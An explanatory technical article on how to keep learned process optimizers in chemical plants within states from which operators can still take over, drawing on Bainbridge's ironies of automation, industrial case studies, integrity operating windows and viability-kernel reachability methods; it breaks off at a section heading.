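# Keeping Process Optimizers Inside States from Which Human Operators Can Recover the Plant

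## What does it mean for operators to be able to recover a plant, and how can an optimizer take that away?

Refineries, chemical works, power stations and water utilities mostly run day and night, with a small crew of operators in a control room. Automatic controllers make nearly all of the minute-by-minute adjustments. For decades, software has also helped decide how hot, at what pressure and how fast a plant should run. Some plants now leave part of that decision to a learned optimizer, which is software trained on plant data or a simulator to choose set points or valve positions that improve profit, energy use or quality. It can find more profitable settings than any the operators have used. But it can also fail, or someone can switch it off, and from that moment (the takeover) the operators have to run the plant from whatever state the optimizer left it in.

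A plant state is recoverable if the crew on duty, with its actual delays, displays and controls, can return the plant from that state to steady operation or shut it down in an orderly way. A shutdown that protective equipment forces because nobody acted in time does not count as recovery. An optimizer can hold a plant steady and within every limit in a state that is not recoverable.

### The layers of control

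The lowest layer consists of single control loops. In each loop, a sensor measures a quantity such as a level, and a controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and moves a valve to reduce the difference. Most of these controllers follow the PID rule (proportional-integral-derivative), which computes the valve position from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Model predictive control (MPC) sits above the loops. It uses a model of how many variables respond to many valves together to plan a series of moves, carries out the first and then plans again. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes how the loops carry out those decisions on the equipment within seconds. Plant staff often call MPC and similar methods advanced process control (APC). The distributed control system (DCS) is the computer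 system that runs the loops and the operators' screens.

At the top, real-time optimization chooses the set points themselves. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the problem in essentially this form:

$$\min_{u} \; J(u,d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi(u,d) \le 0, \quad \psi(u,d) = 0$$

Here $u$ stands for what the plant can adjust, $d$ for disturbances such as a change in the feed, $J$ for the cost of running, $\phi$ for the limits and $\psi$ for the balances that must hold. Conventional real-time optimization usually waits for the plant to settle before solving the problem again, which loses money when disturbances are frequent. The formula has no term for the operators, so two operating points with the same running cost count as equally good, even if one needs correcting every few seconds and the other would stay steady for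 an hour unattended.

Other devices respond to departures from normal running. An alarm sounds when a variable crosses a preset value, and a person then decides how to respond. If the variable goes further, an automatic trip (one of the plant's interlocks) closes valves or stops machines without human action. Relief valves and bursting discs act last. They open under pressure alone and release the vessel's contents, for instance to a flare, before the vessel fails.

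On an ordinary shift, operators take a handover from the previous crew, watch trends, answer alarms, change set points when the feed or the production plan changes, and send colleagues out to check a pump or turn a hand valve. They move some valves by hand all day because nobody has managed to automate them. The plant historian, a database, stores time-stamped measurements, set points and valve positions, but rarely the reason for a change.

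A learned optimizer can act at different levels of this arrangement. Hydrocarbon Processing's *AI's use in chemical plant operations*, a 2022 interview with Hiroaki Kanokogi of the control-system maker Yokogawa, distinguishes AI that moves valves directly, AI that enters set points in the operator's place, and AI that only suggests them. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes uses of reinforcement learning, in which software learns from trials which actions best meet an objective, both at the level of the PID loops and above them. The level affects what operators face if the software stops and they have to take over. If it was writing set points, the loops below can go on holding the last values it sent, but if it was moving the valves, nothing holds those variables until a person or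 another controller steps in.

### Why the best-paying point lies against a limit

*Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) defines active constraints as the limits at which a plant should operate to be economically optimal, given its current disturbances and prices. More throughput generally earns more and less heating costs less, so an optimizer keeps raising throughput and cutting heating until a compressor reaches full speed or a product only just meets its specification. When cost and limits are nearly linear, the best operating point is a corner where several limits are active at once.

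In one of Skogestad's cases, maximizing production can take away one of the ways of controlling pressure. A well feeds gas and liquid to a separator drum. Opening the feed valve raises production until the pressure at the well falls to 170 bar, below which the reservoir may be damaged, or until the gas compressor reaches full speed. At full speed, the compressor can no longer hold the drum at its normal 70 bar. The pressure drifts up, and at 71 bar a different controller begins to close the feed valve. In the larger version of the scheme, reducing the feed eventually eases all seven constraints, so an operator who took over there could go far toward recovering the plant just by cutting the feed.

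Not every process offers such a move. Skogestad's other case is a cattle barn with a single fan, where carbon dioxide should stay below 1,000 parts per million and the temperature between 5 and 20°C. On a cold day, running the fan faster lowers both, so the two limits can conflict. The designer has to decide beforehand which limit to give up (Skogestad lets the temperature fall). Someone who takes over from an optimizer when limits conflict like this has to know quickly which one to give up.

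Skogestad argues that PID loops with simple switching logic can follow changing constraints, so running against a limit is not unique to learned optimizers. Learned optimizers can, however, run the plant in ways that are unfamiliar to operators. A person running a column by hand tends to move one thing, wait, and keep some distance from the limit, which engineers call back-off. A learned policy, which is a fitted function from measurements to actions, can hold several valves in a combination that stays steady only while the policy keeps making corrections. Bloor and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee stability, and that its usual constrained form respects limits only on average, which they consider inadequate for most engineering systems.

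### States within limits, states a controller could save, states a crew could save

Three sets of states are easily confused. The largest contains every state within the plant's limits. The viability kernel is the smaller set of states from which some permitted control action, chosen by an ideal automatic controller if necessary, can keep the plant within those limits indefinitely. The recoverable region contains the states from which the crew on duty could steady the plant or shut it down.

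Suppose a drum's level must stay below 95%, and when the optimizer fails the level starts to climb by 1% a minute. (These figures are invented.) The outlet pump takes half a minute to respond, so at 94.8% the level is still within the limit, but neither an automatic controller nor the crew can prevent the breach. At 90% the controller has ample time, but a crew that needs ten minutes to notice the problem, find the cause and act has only five. For that crew, the recoverable region ends at 85%. If the level climbed by 2% a minute, the region would end at 75%, so whether the crew can recover the drum depends on the imbalance between inflow and outflow as well as the level.

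The recoverable region may include states from which a controller could not save the plant, because operators can send someone to open a hand valve that no controller can reach. In a fast upset, however, operators mostly have the same valves as the controller and respond more slowly. An optimizer that respects every limit may therefore spend months outside the recoverable region without setting off an alarm.

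In some plants, the automatic trip should handle such cases. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she called for a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. She thought nobody should build the process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

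Many plants are expensive to stop, though. A trip loses production and often leaves off-specification material behind. It can cool hot equipment fast enough to stress the metal, and it can upset neighbouring units by cutting off their feed or steam. The restart is a hazardous phase in which the plant passes through temperatures and flows that do not occur in normal operation. Bainbridge observed that start-up may be manual even where normal operation and shutdown are automatic, so a trip can leave the crew with a harder job a few hours later. A trip also has some chance of failing each time it is needed, and an optimizer whose every failure ends in a trip makes it needed more often.

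### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about operators in this position. She argued that designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Operators need practice to do both jobs, and the automation has removed that practice.

Operators lose manual skill first. Bainbridge cites studies which found that experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while novices make it swing around the target. The skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may set the process swinging, and then have trouble telling whether a fault or misjudged corrections are the cause. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades in the same way. Operators also need time to build a picture of the plant's current state. In manual plants,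 they would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get the feel of the process. An operator who must act in the first minute of a takeover doesn't have that time. Since a takeover usually means that something is already wrong, Bainbridge argues that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

Watching the screens does not make up for this. According to the vigilance studies she cites, even a well-motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. If a plant has installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, operators have no sound standard for checking those decisions in real time. Automatic control can also hide failing equipment by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. She recommended that operators take hands-on control for part of each shift or, failing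 that, practice on a simulator. She also thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might require the most spending on training.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short analytical paper that measures no takeovers itself and relies on a few earlier experiments, but its argument has held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three domains and found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. Bainbridge worried about operators losing practice at running a process they had once run by hand. A learned optimizer adds a problem she did not have to consider, because it can move the plant to an operating point that only the optimizer has ever used, where the crew has never practiced.

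### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

One plant has operated under this arrangement for more than four years. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, purifies butadiene in a distillation column at Yokkaichi. The column's liquid level has to stay steady while the plant uses as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 report of a talk at Yokogawa's user conference, says operators used to manage this by moving two valves about every 15 minutes. Yokogawa supplied the software and sponsored the report. Earlier statements support the report's outline, but they also come from the seller and a satisfied customer.

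The software is a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. According to Control Global, the engineers trained it on a dynamic simulator built from plant data, then ran it for six months as an adviser, with operators reviewing its valve settings and typing the accepted ones into the DCS. After that, it moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks active. It ran the process for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover. In a joint statement, Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials (Yokogawa, 2023) announced its formal adoption after it had controlled the process for almost a year, while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. They reported a 40% saving in steam compared with manual control; according to a footnote, that figure refers to the steam previously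 used to maintain the liquid level.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls taking several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. A colleague said that the software can work two valves at the same time, which a person cannot, and that it sometimes makes moves "that humans would never think of". The operators have since grown comfortable with it, and staff see the unusual moves as something to learn from.

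When asked about the risks, the staff said they could simply stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation. But in the same interview they said they had tried and failed to automate those valves with the DCS and with APC. Going back therefore means an operator moving the valves by hand again, after a gap of more than four years as of 2026. That may be easy, since people once managed the column at 15-minute intervals and the software keeps the level within 5% of its target, so a crew would probably start from somewhere familiar. Still, neither the joint statement nor the interview reports how any crew did on taking the valves back, and the 35-day run didn't test this because no one had to take over. Masataka Masutani, general manager of production technology at JSR, which then owned the plant, said in JPT's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls Plant for 35 Days* that the work had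 relied on operators' experience. In the 2023 statement, he counted the retirement of experienced staff among the industry's severe challenges.

### How far plants have gone

Other deployments control more than two valves. The refiner ENEOS, working with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, has AI in regular operation on a crude distillation unit at Kawasaki, with 24 key factors to control and 930 sensors to monitor, according to ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. ENEOS says that the unit demands a high level of human skill and presents the system as independent of that skill. Taking back 24 interacting variables would demand much more of a crew than taking back two valves. AI control tools are also becoming ordinary products. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a press release in Japanese, announces that a version of the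 company's main control system with AI functions as standard will be on sale from 19 November 2026.

Some companies have the optimizer recommend changes and leave the decision to the operator. In November 2026, the German chemical company Evonik described one such system, COMPAS, which recommends operating points for separating 1-butene at its Oxeno business. Its engineers trained it on more than a million simulated scenarios because plant records cover only a fraction of the possible states. In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6%, partly because the plants ran with smaller safety margins than they traditionally keep. Operators make each change themselves, but they may still reach an operating point that no earlier crew has run.

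Honeywell, by contrast, is testing AI agents that handle abnormal situations on the operator's behalf, the cases that, in Bainbridge's account, automation left to people. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a live proof of concept at Borouge International's complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Honeywell offers the product partly as an answer to retirements, since it should let less experienced operators run a plant as a veteran would. Those less experienced operators will have to take over if the agents fail during an upset.

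## Which limits do plants already enforce, and do they protect the operator?

The simplest way to confine a learned optimizer is to keep it within the limits a plant already has on most of its important variables. Engineers set these limits mainly to protect equipment and contain hazardous material, so the limits may not keep the plant in a state from which a crew could take over.

### From target range to design limit

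The limits on a variable such as temperature are nested. The target range, where the plant normally runs, is the innermost. If the temperature reaches the alarm limit, operators look for the cause and try to correct it. The safe operating limit is further out, and beyond it staff treat operation as unsafe and must take a set action, such as shutting the unit down. At the trip point, automatic equipment acts without them. The design limit is the temperature up to which the designers calculated that the equipment would hold its pressure. Plants differ in how close they set the trip to the safe operating limit, and many variables have no trip.

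US law requires some of these limits. Section 1910.119 of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) applies, with some exceptions, to processes that hold more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. The employer must record safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and evaluate the consequences of going outside them. The operating procedures must give the steps for correcting or avoiding each deviation, and the conditions that require an emergency shutdown. The employer must certify the procedures every year and revalidate the hazard analysis behind them at least every five years.

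The duty to write down corrective steps is the closest the rule comes to requiring recoverability. But the employer chooses the limits and doesn't have to show that a crew could complete the steps in time. Installing an optimizer would probably count as a change in technology, which the employer must review and train people for beforehand. However, the rule does not list a new combination of set points as a change, so an optimizer could run the plant at a new combination every day, inside the written limits, without prompting another review. A nonmandatory appendix adds that operating instructions for computer-controlled processes need to describe the software's logic, since operators may not be able to see it otherwise. This is hard for a learned policy, which has no written rules to describe.

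### Integrity operating windows

Some damage, such as pipe corrosion, builds up over months or years even when a plant runs well below its design limits. Refineries and petrochemical plants therefore also use integrity operating windows, which are ranges for process variables, set so that equipment does not degrade faster than planned. The American Petroleum Institute (API) describes them in *Integrity Operating Windows* (RP 584, second edition, December 2021), a recommended practice whose stated purpose is to minimize unexpected degradation that could lead to a loss of containment.

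A window starts from a damage mechanism. Davis, in *Implementing an 'Integrity Operating Window' Program*, describes how a team of corrosion, materials and process engineers goes through a unit and compares the material of each part with the fluid flowing through it, including the fluid's temperature and speed. They list the ways each part could corrode, crack or weaken. For each one, they look for a variable that operators can control and the value at which the damage becomes unacceptable. They then rank the possible failures by likelihood and consequence, which determines which of three levels each limit belongs to. They also check that the instruments would reveal an excursion, and write the response to it. The examples below come from a 2020 article on crude oil units in the magazine CEP. Like Davis, the article follows the first edition of the practice.

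| Level | Effect of exceeding it | Response and time allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Rapid damage, possibly a leak | Operators act immediately, usually on an alarm | Acidic water at the top of the crude distillation tower |
| Standard | Faster corrosion or cracking if the excursion lasts | Operators and specialists correct it within a period that depends on the rate of damage | More sulfur in the feed, which speeds corrosion above 500°F (260°C) |
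| Informational | A possible problem in the long run | Usually none from operators; specialists follow the trend and may change inspections | Nitrogen in the feed, which can lead to salts that pit the metal |

The suggested response to the acidic water is to check that the neutralizer injection pump is working, then inject more neutralizer or more wash water.

### A furnace tube

In a fired heater, burners heat tubes that carry process fluid. Hot metal under pressure slowly stretches (engineers call this creep), so a tube's temperature determines how long it will last. API recommends two limits on the metal temperature. The reliability limit is the temperature at which the tube would last 100,000 hours, and the safety limit is the higher temperature at which it would last 20,000 hours.

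The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) examined how Marathon Petroleum applied such rules in *Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025). The company's standard required the tube temperature alarm to be set at the lowest of three temperatures. For the lower, radiant part of a heater at Martinez, California, these were 1,108°F for a tube life of 100,000 hours, 1,120°F for the strength of the metal, and 880°F, which is 100°F above the highest temperature the tubes should reach in normal service. The alarm should therefore have been at 880°F, but the site had set it at 1,100°F, only 20°F below the design limit. Marathon's standards did not require a safe operating limit for the tube metal temperature, and the site had none.

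On the night of 18 November 2023, during a start-up, an open valve let much of the flow bypass the heater. The flow meter was upstream of the bypass and still showed adequate flow, so the low-flow trip did not activate. At about 11:30 p.m., tubes in the upper part of the heater passed their alarm limit of 790°F. The procedure for that alarm was to troubleshoot, so the operators raised the flow (which also bypassed the heater), adjusted the air and finally sent a colleague to turn off individual burners by hand. At 12:21 a.m., with some tubes above 1,700°F, one burst, and the fire burned more than 80% of the colleague's body.

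The control room could have shut the heater down remotely at any time in those 51 minutes. Staff told the investigators that they kept troubleshooting because no alarm had gone off at the higher level, where troubleshooting must stop. The heater had one such limit, on the temperature of the fluid leaving the tubes, but the fluid never reached it. Some tubes had passed 1,100°F by 11:45, so a shutdown limit on the tube metal temperature, set near the design temperature, would probably have given the crew about half an hour to act. No optimizer was involved, but the case shows how a well-chosen safe operating limit can enlarge the recoverable region, because a crew with a prescribed action doesn't have to work out what is wrong before taking it.

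### Turning the limits into bounds

Plants already build these limits into their control systems as alerts and alarms, a step that Inspectioneering's *Integrity Operating Windows an Integral Part of Asset Integrity* (2025) describes. To impose them on an optimizer, an engineer adds a pair of bounds for each limited variable $y_i$ to the constraints $\phi(u,d) \le 0$ in the optimization problem:

$$y_i^{\min} + b_i \;\le\; y_i \;\le\; y_i^{\max} - b_i$$

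Here $b_i$ is the back-off, which allows for measurement error and disturbances. Standard limits also depend on how long an excursion lasts, so the software has to track the hours as well. Other limits apply to quantities that a laboratory may measure only once a week. Without a reliable estimate of the quantity between samples, an optimizer that changes the plant every minute could cross one of these limits several days before anyone knew.

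One advantage of these limits is that an auditor can trace 880°F back to a data sheet and a calculation, and can check in the plant historian whether the optimizer kept to it. Another is that specific people can be made responsible for the limits. CEP recommends a named steward for each unit, a review of all windows at least every quarter, and a written record of what operators did about each excursion. However, Hall (2024), in *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment*, reports that sites often define windows without a full program for managing them, or let the program lapse. At Martinez, the CSB could not find out how the company had chosen its safe operating limits because the site had not documented the basis for them.

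### Within every limit, with no cooling to spare

Even well-kept windows have a narrow purpose. The API practice does not cover windows for avoiding operating errors or for normal process control, and it leaves design and procedures to handle some damage from short, unexpected upsets. A standard limit includes the time the metal can tolerate, which may be weeks, but it does not indicate whether a crew could bring the plant back in ten minutes.

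Another weakness is that most limits apply to one variable at a time. An optimizer will tend to settle where several variables are at their limits at once, possibly in a combination that no crew has encountered.

Suppose a reactor runs at 80°C, with a safe operating limit of 95°C and an alarm at 85°C. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The reaction gives off heat, which cooling water carries away. With the cooling valve fully open, the most heat the water can remove is

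$$Q_{\max} = UA\,(T - T_c)$$

where $T$ is the reactor temperature, $T_c$ the water temperature and $UA$ the heat that passes for each degree of difference between them. If $UA$ is 40 kW/°C and the water is at 30°C, $Q_{\max}$ is 2,000 kW. The optimizer has found that more feed pays, and has raised it until the reaction releases 1,960 kW. Temperature, feed and cooling water are all within their limits, and the temperature is perfectly steady. But the cooling valve is almost fully open.

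While the optimizer runs, it can trim the feed whenever the cooling water warms. Suppose it fails, leaving its last set points in place, and the water then warms to 33°C, still within its limit of 35°C. $Q_{\max}$ falls to 1,880 kW, which is 80 kW less than needed to hold the temperature steady. If the contents need 24 MJ to warm by one degree, and the reaction rate doubles with every 10°C, their temperature rises by only 2°C in the first five minutes. The rise then accelerates, and the temperature reaches the alarm after about seven and a half minutes and the safe operating limit less than three minutes later. If the reaction had been releasing 1,500 kW, the same warming of the water would have left 380 kW to spare, and the temperature loop would have opened the valve a little further.

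Engineers could write a limit for this by requiring $Q_{\max}$ to exceed the heat released by some margin, or by forbidding the optimizer from holding the cooling valve more than, say, 85% open. Plants do sometimes limit combinations. After a heater accident in which flow bypassed the tubes, LyondellBasell began to alarm the difference between two outlet temperatures, because that difference can reveal lost flow when neither temperature does so alone. Under older guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), companies should also demonstrate that cooling can cope with the most extreme reaction conditions. A plant that had demonstrated this for the optimizer's whole box would have ruled out the state in the example. But to choose the margin, engineers need to know how long the crew would take to respond, and they can't get that from the equipment data or the damage mechanisms.

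### Do alarm settings already allow for the operator?

HSE says that an alarm should be set so that the operator has time to assess the situation and act. The engineer considers an upset, estimates how fast the variable would move, and places the alarm far enough ahead of the limit to allow that time. This largely answers the objection that the limits leave out the operator's time, provided that the upset starts from a state like those the engineer considered and moves no faster than assumed.

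In the reactor example, an engineer who expected a rise of 1°C a minute would have set the alarm at 85°C to give operators ten minutes. At the optimizer's operating point, the same alarm gives them less than three minutes. The alarm reviewers made no error, since they had no reason to consider a reactor with its cooling capacity nearly used up.

Something similar happened at Martinez, without an optimizer. After the fire, Marathon lowered the shutdown limit on the outlet fluid from 1,100 to 850°F. The site expects operators to respond to such an alarm within five minutes, but the CSB calculated that on the night of the accident, an alarm at the new limit would have sounded less than two minutes before the tube burst. Operators would not have had the full five minutes because the fluid's temperature lagged far behind the metal's during the upset.

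Alarm reviews also make assumptions about how often operators will have to act. HSE assumes that, in a well-designed system, an operator fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best. If an optimizer disengaged once a month in states that needed prompt action, a one-in-ten failure rate would mean 1.2 failures a year, and the trip would have to act each time. HSE classes a protective system as low-demand only if it has to act no more than once a year, so a trip designed for low demand would be acting more often than its designers had planned.

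The allowance is weakest in states that nobody has reviewed. In February 2015, a machine trip at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, put its catalytic cracking unit into a standby mode called "safe park", which automatically stops the feed and injects steam (Marsh, 2023, *Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion*). Two days later, while staff were preparing for maintenance, a change in pressure let hydrocarbons flow backward through the unit and explode in a device that cleans its exhaust gas. CSB's *Status Change Summary* says the refinery had been operating the unit without establishing safe operating limits or shutdown criteria in advance. Unlike Torrance in standby, a plant with a learned optimizer will usually have limits, but people may have worked them out for quite different states. HSE's guidance calls direct control by a learning system "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment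 of its risks. To cover operator takeover, that assessment would have to include alarm response times from the operating points the optimizer is likely to choose.

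## How can one calculate the states from which control can still be kept?

Engineers set alarms and operating windows by considering particular upsets one at a time. Control theory offers a more general method, which uses a model of the plant, its limits, the range of its valves and the size of its disturbances to calculate every state from which some controller could keep the plant within those limits. The calculation assumes an ideal automatic controller, so in a fast upset the crew can recover the plant from only some of these states.

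### A reactor with one state

The model is a rule that gives the plant's next state from its present one:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k), \qquad x_k \in X,\quad u_k \in U,\quad d_k \in D$$

The state $x_k$ lists the quantities the model needs to predict the plant's behavior, such as the temperatures, levels and compositions at step $k$. The constraint set $X$ contains the states within limits. The set $U$ contains the permitted inputs; for example, no input can open a valve beyond its fully open position. The set $D$ contains the disturbances that the plant should withstand.

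An invented reactor with a single state is enough to show most of the ideas. Let $x$ be its temperature in kelvins above the point that neutral cooling holds, $c$ the extra cooling and $d$ a disturbance, such as warmer feed. With time in minutes,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.1x + d - c, \qquad 0 \le x \le 25,\quad 0 \le c \le 2,\quad 0 \le d \le 0.5$$

The term $0.1x$ is there because a hotter reactor reacts faster and heats itself. At 25 K, a trip shuts the reactor down.

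Suppose the disturbance is at its worst and the extra cooling is fully on. The temperature then changes at a rate of $0.1x - 1.5$, which is zero at $x = (2 - 0.5)/0.1 = 15$ K. Below 15 K, the reactor cools. Above 15 K, it heats up, and no controller can do better because there is no more cooling to apply. From a starting temperature $x_0$,

$$x(t) = 15 + (x_0 - 15)\,e^{0.1t}$$

so the reactor trips after 23 minutes from 16 K, and after 7 minutes from 20 K. Every state between 15 and 25 K is within limits, yet even a perfect controller can lose the reactor from there.

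This reactor can be steady in such a state, as the earlier one was with its cooling valve almost fully open. While the disturbance $d$ is zero, 1.8 K/min of extra cooling holds the reactor at 18 K. If $d$ then rises to 0.5 K/min, the reactor trips 12 minutes later, even with full cooling.

### Kernels, invariant sets and backward reachable sets

Once the plant leaves the viability kernel, as Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, point out, it fails within a finite time, even if it has not failed yet. Without disturbances, the kernel is

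$$\mathrm{Viab}(X) = \{x_0 \in X : \text{some } u_0, u_1, \ldots \in U \text{ keep } x_k \in X \text{ for all } k\}$$

For the reactor with $d = 0$, the kernel runs from 0 to 20 K, since full cooling can just hold 20 K. If the controller also has to withstand every disturbance in $D$, the set shrinks to what mathematicians call the discriminating kernel, here 0 to 15 K. It is the largest set $K$ within $X$ that satisfies

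$$\text{for every } x \in K \text{ there is a } u \in U \text{ such that } f(x,u,d) \in K \text{ for every } d \in D$$

The order of the words in this definition means that the controller must commit to an action before it knows the disturbance. The definition in *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (Mitchell, Budzis and Bolyachevets, 2019) has the same requirement. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2025) gives a less strict definition, which lets the controller choose its action to suit the disturbance. The stricter order is more prudent for a plant because instruments often reveal a disturbance only through its effects.

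A control invariant set is any set that a suitable controller can keep the plant from leaving. The range from 0 to 10 K is one, and 0 to 15 K is the largest, so 0 to 18 K is not control invariant. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that one would ideally compute the largest such set and keep the plant inside it, but that this is difficult for nonlinear systems with limited inputs. A smaller invariant set is just as safe, but it forbids some acceptable states, which may reduce profit.

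One can also work backward from a target. If the target is failure, the backward reachable set contains every state from which no controller can avoid it. In the reactor, these are the states above 15 K, and the kernel is the rest of $X$. If the target is a goal, the backward reachable set contains the states from which a controller can reach the goal despite the disturbances.

Working backward from a goal matches recovery more closely than the kernel does, because the kernel includes states from which the plant can only be held just inside a limit. At exactly 15 K, with the disturbance stuck at its worst, full cooling holds the reactor indefinitely but never cools it. Cooling it to 5 K takes 23 minutes from 14 K and 7 minutes from 10 K. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) combines the two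 kinds of target in the reach-avoid set, which contains the states from which a controller can reach a goal without failing on the way.

*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) takes the plant's steady states as the goal. The states that can reach one of them within $M$ steps, without leaving the limits, form a control invariant set. This is because each step can bring the plant closer to a steady state, and the plant can stay there once it arrives. An engineer could restrict the goal to steady states that the operators know how to run.

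### Removing states until nothing changes

The basic algorithm finds the kernel by elimination:

1. Start with all the states within limits.
2. For each remaining state, look for an action that keeps the next state among the remaining ones, whatever the disturbance.
3. Remove the states for which no such action exists.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a pass removes nothing.

In symbols, $K_0 = X$ and

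$$K_{n+1} = \{x \in K_n : \text{some } u \in U \text{ gives } f(x,u,d) \in K_n \text{ for every } d \in D\}$$

If the controller of the example reactor acts once a minute, the first pass removes the states above 24.05 K, because they would pass 25 K within a minute even under full cooling. The second pass removes those above 23.19 K, because even full cooling would leave them in the strip removed by the first pass. After $n$ passes, the upper edge is at $15 + 10e^{-0.1n}$, which is 18.7 K after ten passes and 15.07 K after fifty. It approaches 15 K but never reaches it.

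The intermediate set $K_n$ contains the states from which a controller can stay within limits for at least $n$ minutes. If an engineer stops after twenty passes and treats the result as the safe region, that region extends to 16.4 K, and a reactor near its edge can trip a little over twenty minutes later.

Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, run the elimination on pairs of states and actions, using an 800-by-800 grid for a simple model of a running leg. They remove every pair that leads outside the current set, then every state that has no pair left. The surviving pairs show how much choice a controller has in each state, and a run-time check could look up an optimizer's proposals among them. Heim and Spröwitz note that if only one action survives in each state, the controller will be very sensitive to uncertainty. The reactor has only one workable action at 15 K,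 which is full cooling, but at 10 K any extra cooling between 1.5 and 2 K/min prevents a rise.

### The same calculation in continuous time

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability replaces the yes-or-no label of each state with a number. It starts from a margin function $h_0(x)$, which is positive within limits and negative outside them. For the upper limit of the reactor, this can be $25 - x$. The method then asks how small the margin would become over a given period under the best possible control. Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues (2023), in *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write the equation for this value without disturbances:

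$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial t} + \min\left[0,\; \max_{u \in U} \nabla h \cdot f(x,u)\right] = 0, \qquad h(x,0) = h_0(x)$$

Here $f$ gives the rate of change of the state, and time runs backward from zero, so $t = -20$ means a period of 20 minutes. $\nabla h \cdot f$ is the rate at which the margin changes as the plant moves. The minimum with zero ensures that a longer period can never raise the value, since a margin lost at any moment still counts. As the period grows without end, the states whose value stays at or above zero form the viability kernel. To include disturbances, one takes the worst $d$ as well as the best $u$.

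At 16 K, the reactor has a margin of 9 K. Under full cooling and the worst disturbance, the smallest margin is 2.6 K over the next 20 minutes and about −10 K over 30 minutes. Below 15 K, lengthening the period does not reduce the smallest margin, because the controller can stop the temperature from rising.

An engineer who already has a candidate set can check it without solving the equation. By Nagumo's theorem, which Tonkens and colleagues use, a set with a smooth boundary is control invariant if, at every point on the boundary, some permitted action stops the plant from moving outward. The set that ends at 15 K passes because the outward speed there is $0.1 \times 15 + 0.5 - 2 = 0$, but a set that ends at 18 K fails because the outward speed there is 0.3 K/min.

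### Errors on the safe side and on the wrong side

A computer cannot examine infinitely many states, so most programs divide the state space into a grid. How a program treats the states between grid points determines whether its answer errs on the safe side. The table shows the reactor in one-minute steps, with full cooling and the worst disturbance.

| Calculation | Upper edge of the "safe" region | Result |
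|---|---|---|
| Exact | 15 K | Correct |
| Grid points 1 K apart, each outcome rounded to the nearest point | 19 K | Labels lost states safe |
| Cells 0.5 K wide, kept if any state in the cell might remain | 20 K | Labels lost states safe |
| Cells 2 K wide, kept only if every state in the cell is sure to remain | 14 K | Errs on the safe side |

The rounding error arises because the temperature rises from 19 K to 19.42 K in a minute and the program rounds it back to 19 K. The reactor therefore seems to stay at 19 K forever on the grid, when it actually trips after about nine minutes.

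Tabbara and colleagues note that when established methods compute a viability kernel on a finite grid, the result may neither lie inside the true kernel nor contain it, so it may include unsafe states. Standard Hamilton-Jacobi solvers become exact only as the grid spacing approaches zero, and at any practical spacing they guarantee neither an inner nor an outer approximation.

Tabbara and colleagues compute where a whole cell of states could go. They follow the cell's center for one step and draw a box around the result, large enough to contain the outcome for every other state in the cell. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the value. If the lower bound is above zero, the entire cell is safe. If the upper bound is zero or less, the entire cell is lost, provided that the calculation covers every permitted action. The program splits undecided cells and repeats the calculation, and the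 engineer can count any that remain undecided as lost. In reach-avoid problems, the lower bound also limits how long the controller will take to reach the goal, which helps in planning a recovery. The method assumes that the plant follows the model exactly, without disturbances.

Whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate a set depends on what the set represents. Wetzlinger and Althoff explain that when the exact set cannot be computed, a set of states that cannot avoid failure must be overestimated, while a set of states from which a controller can reach a goal must be underestimated. A kernel must also be underestimated. Before an engineer confines an optimizer to a computed region, whoever supplies the calculation should be able to say whether it overestimates or underestimates the true region.

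### How large a model can the methods handle?

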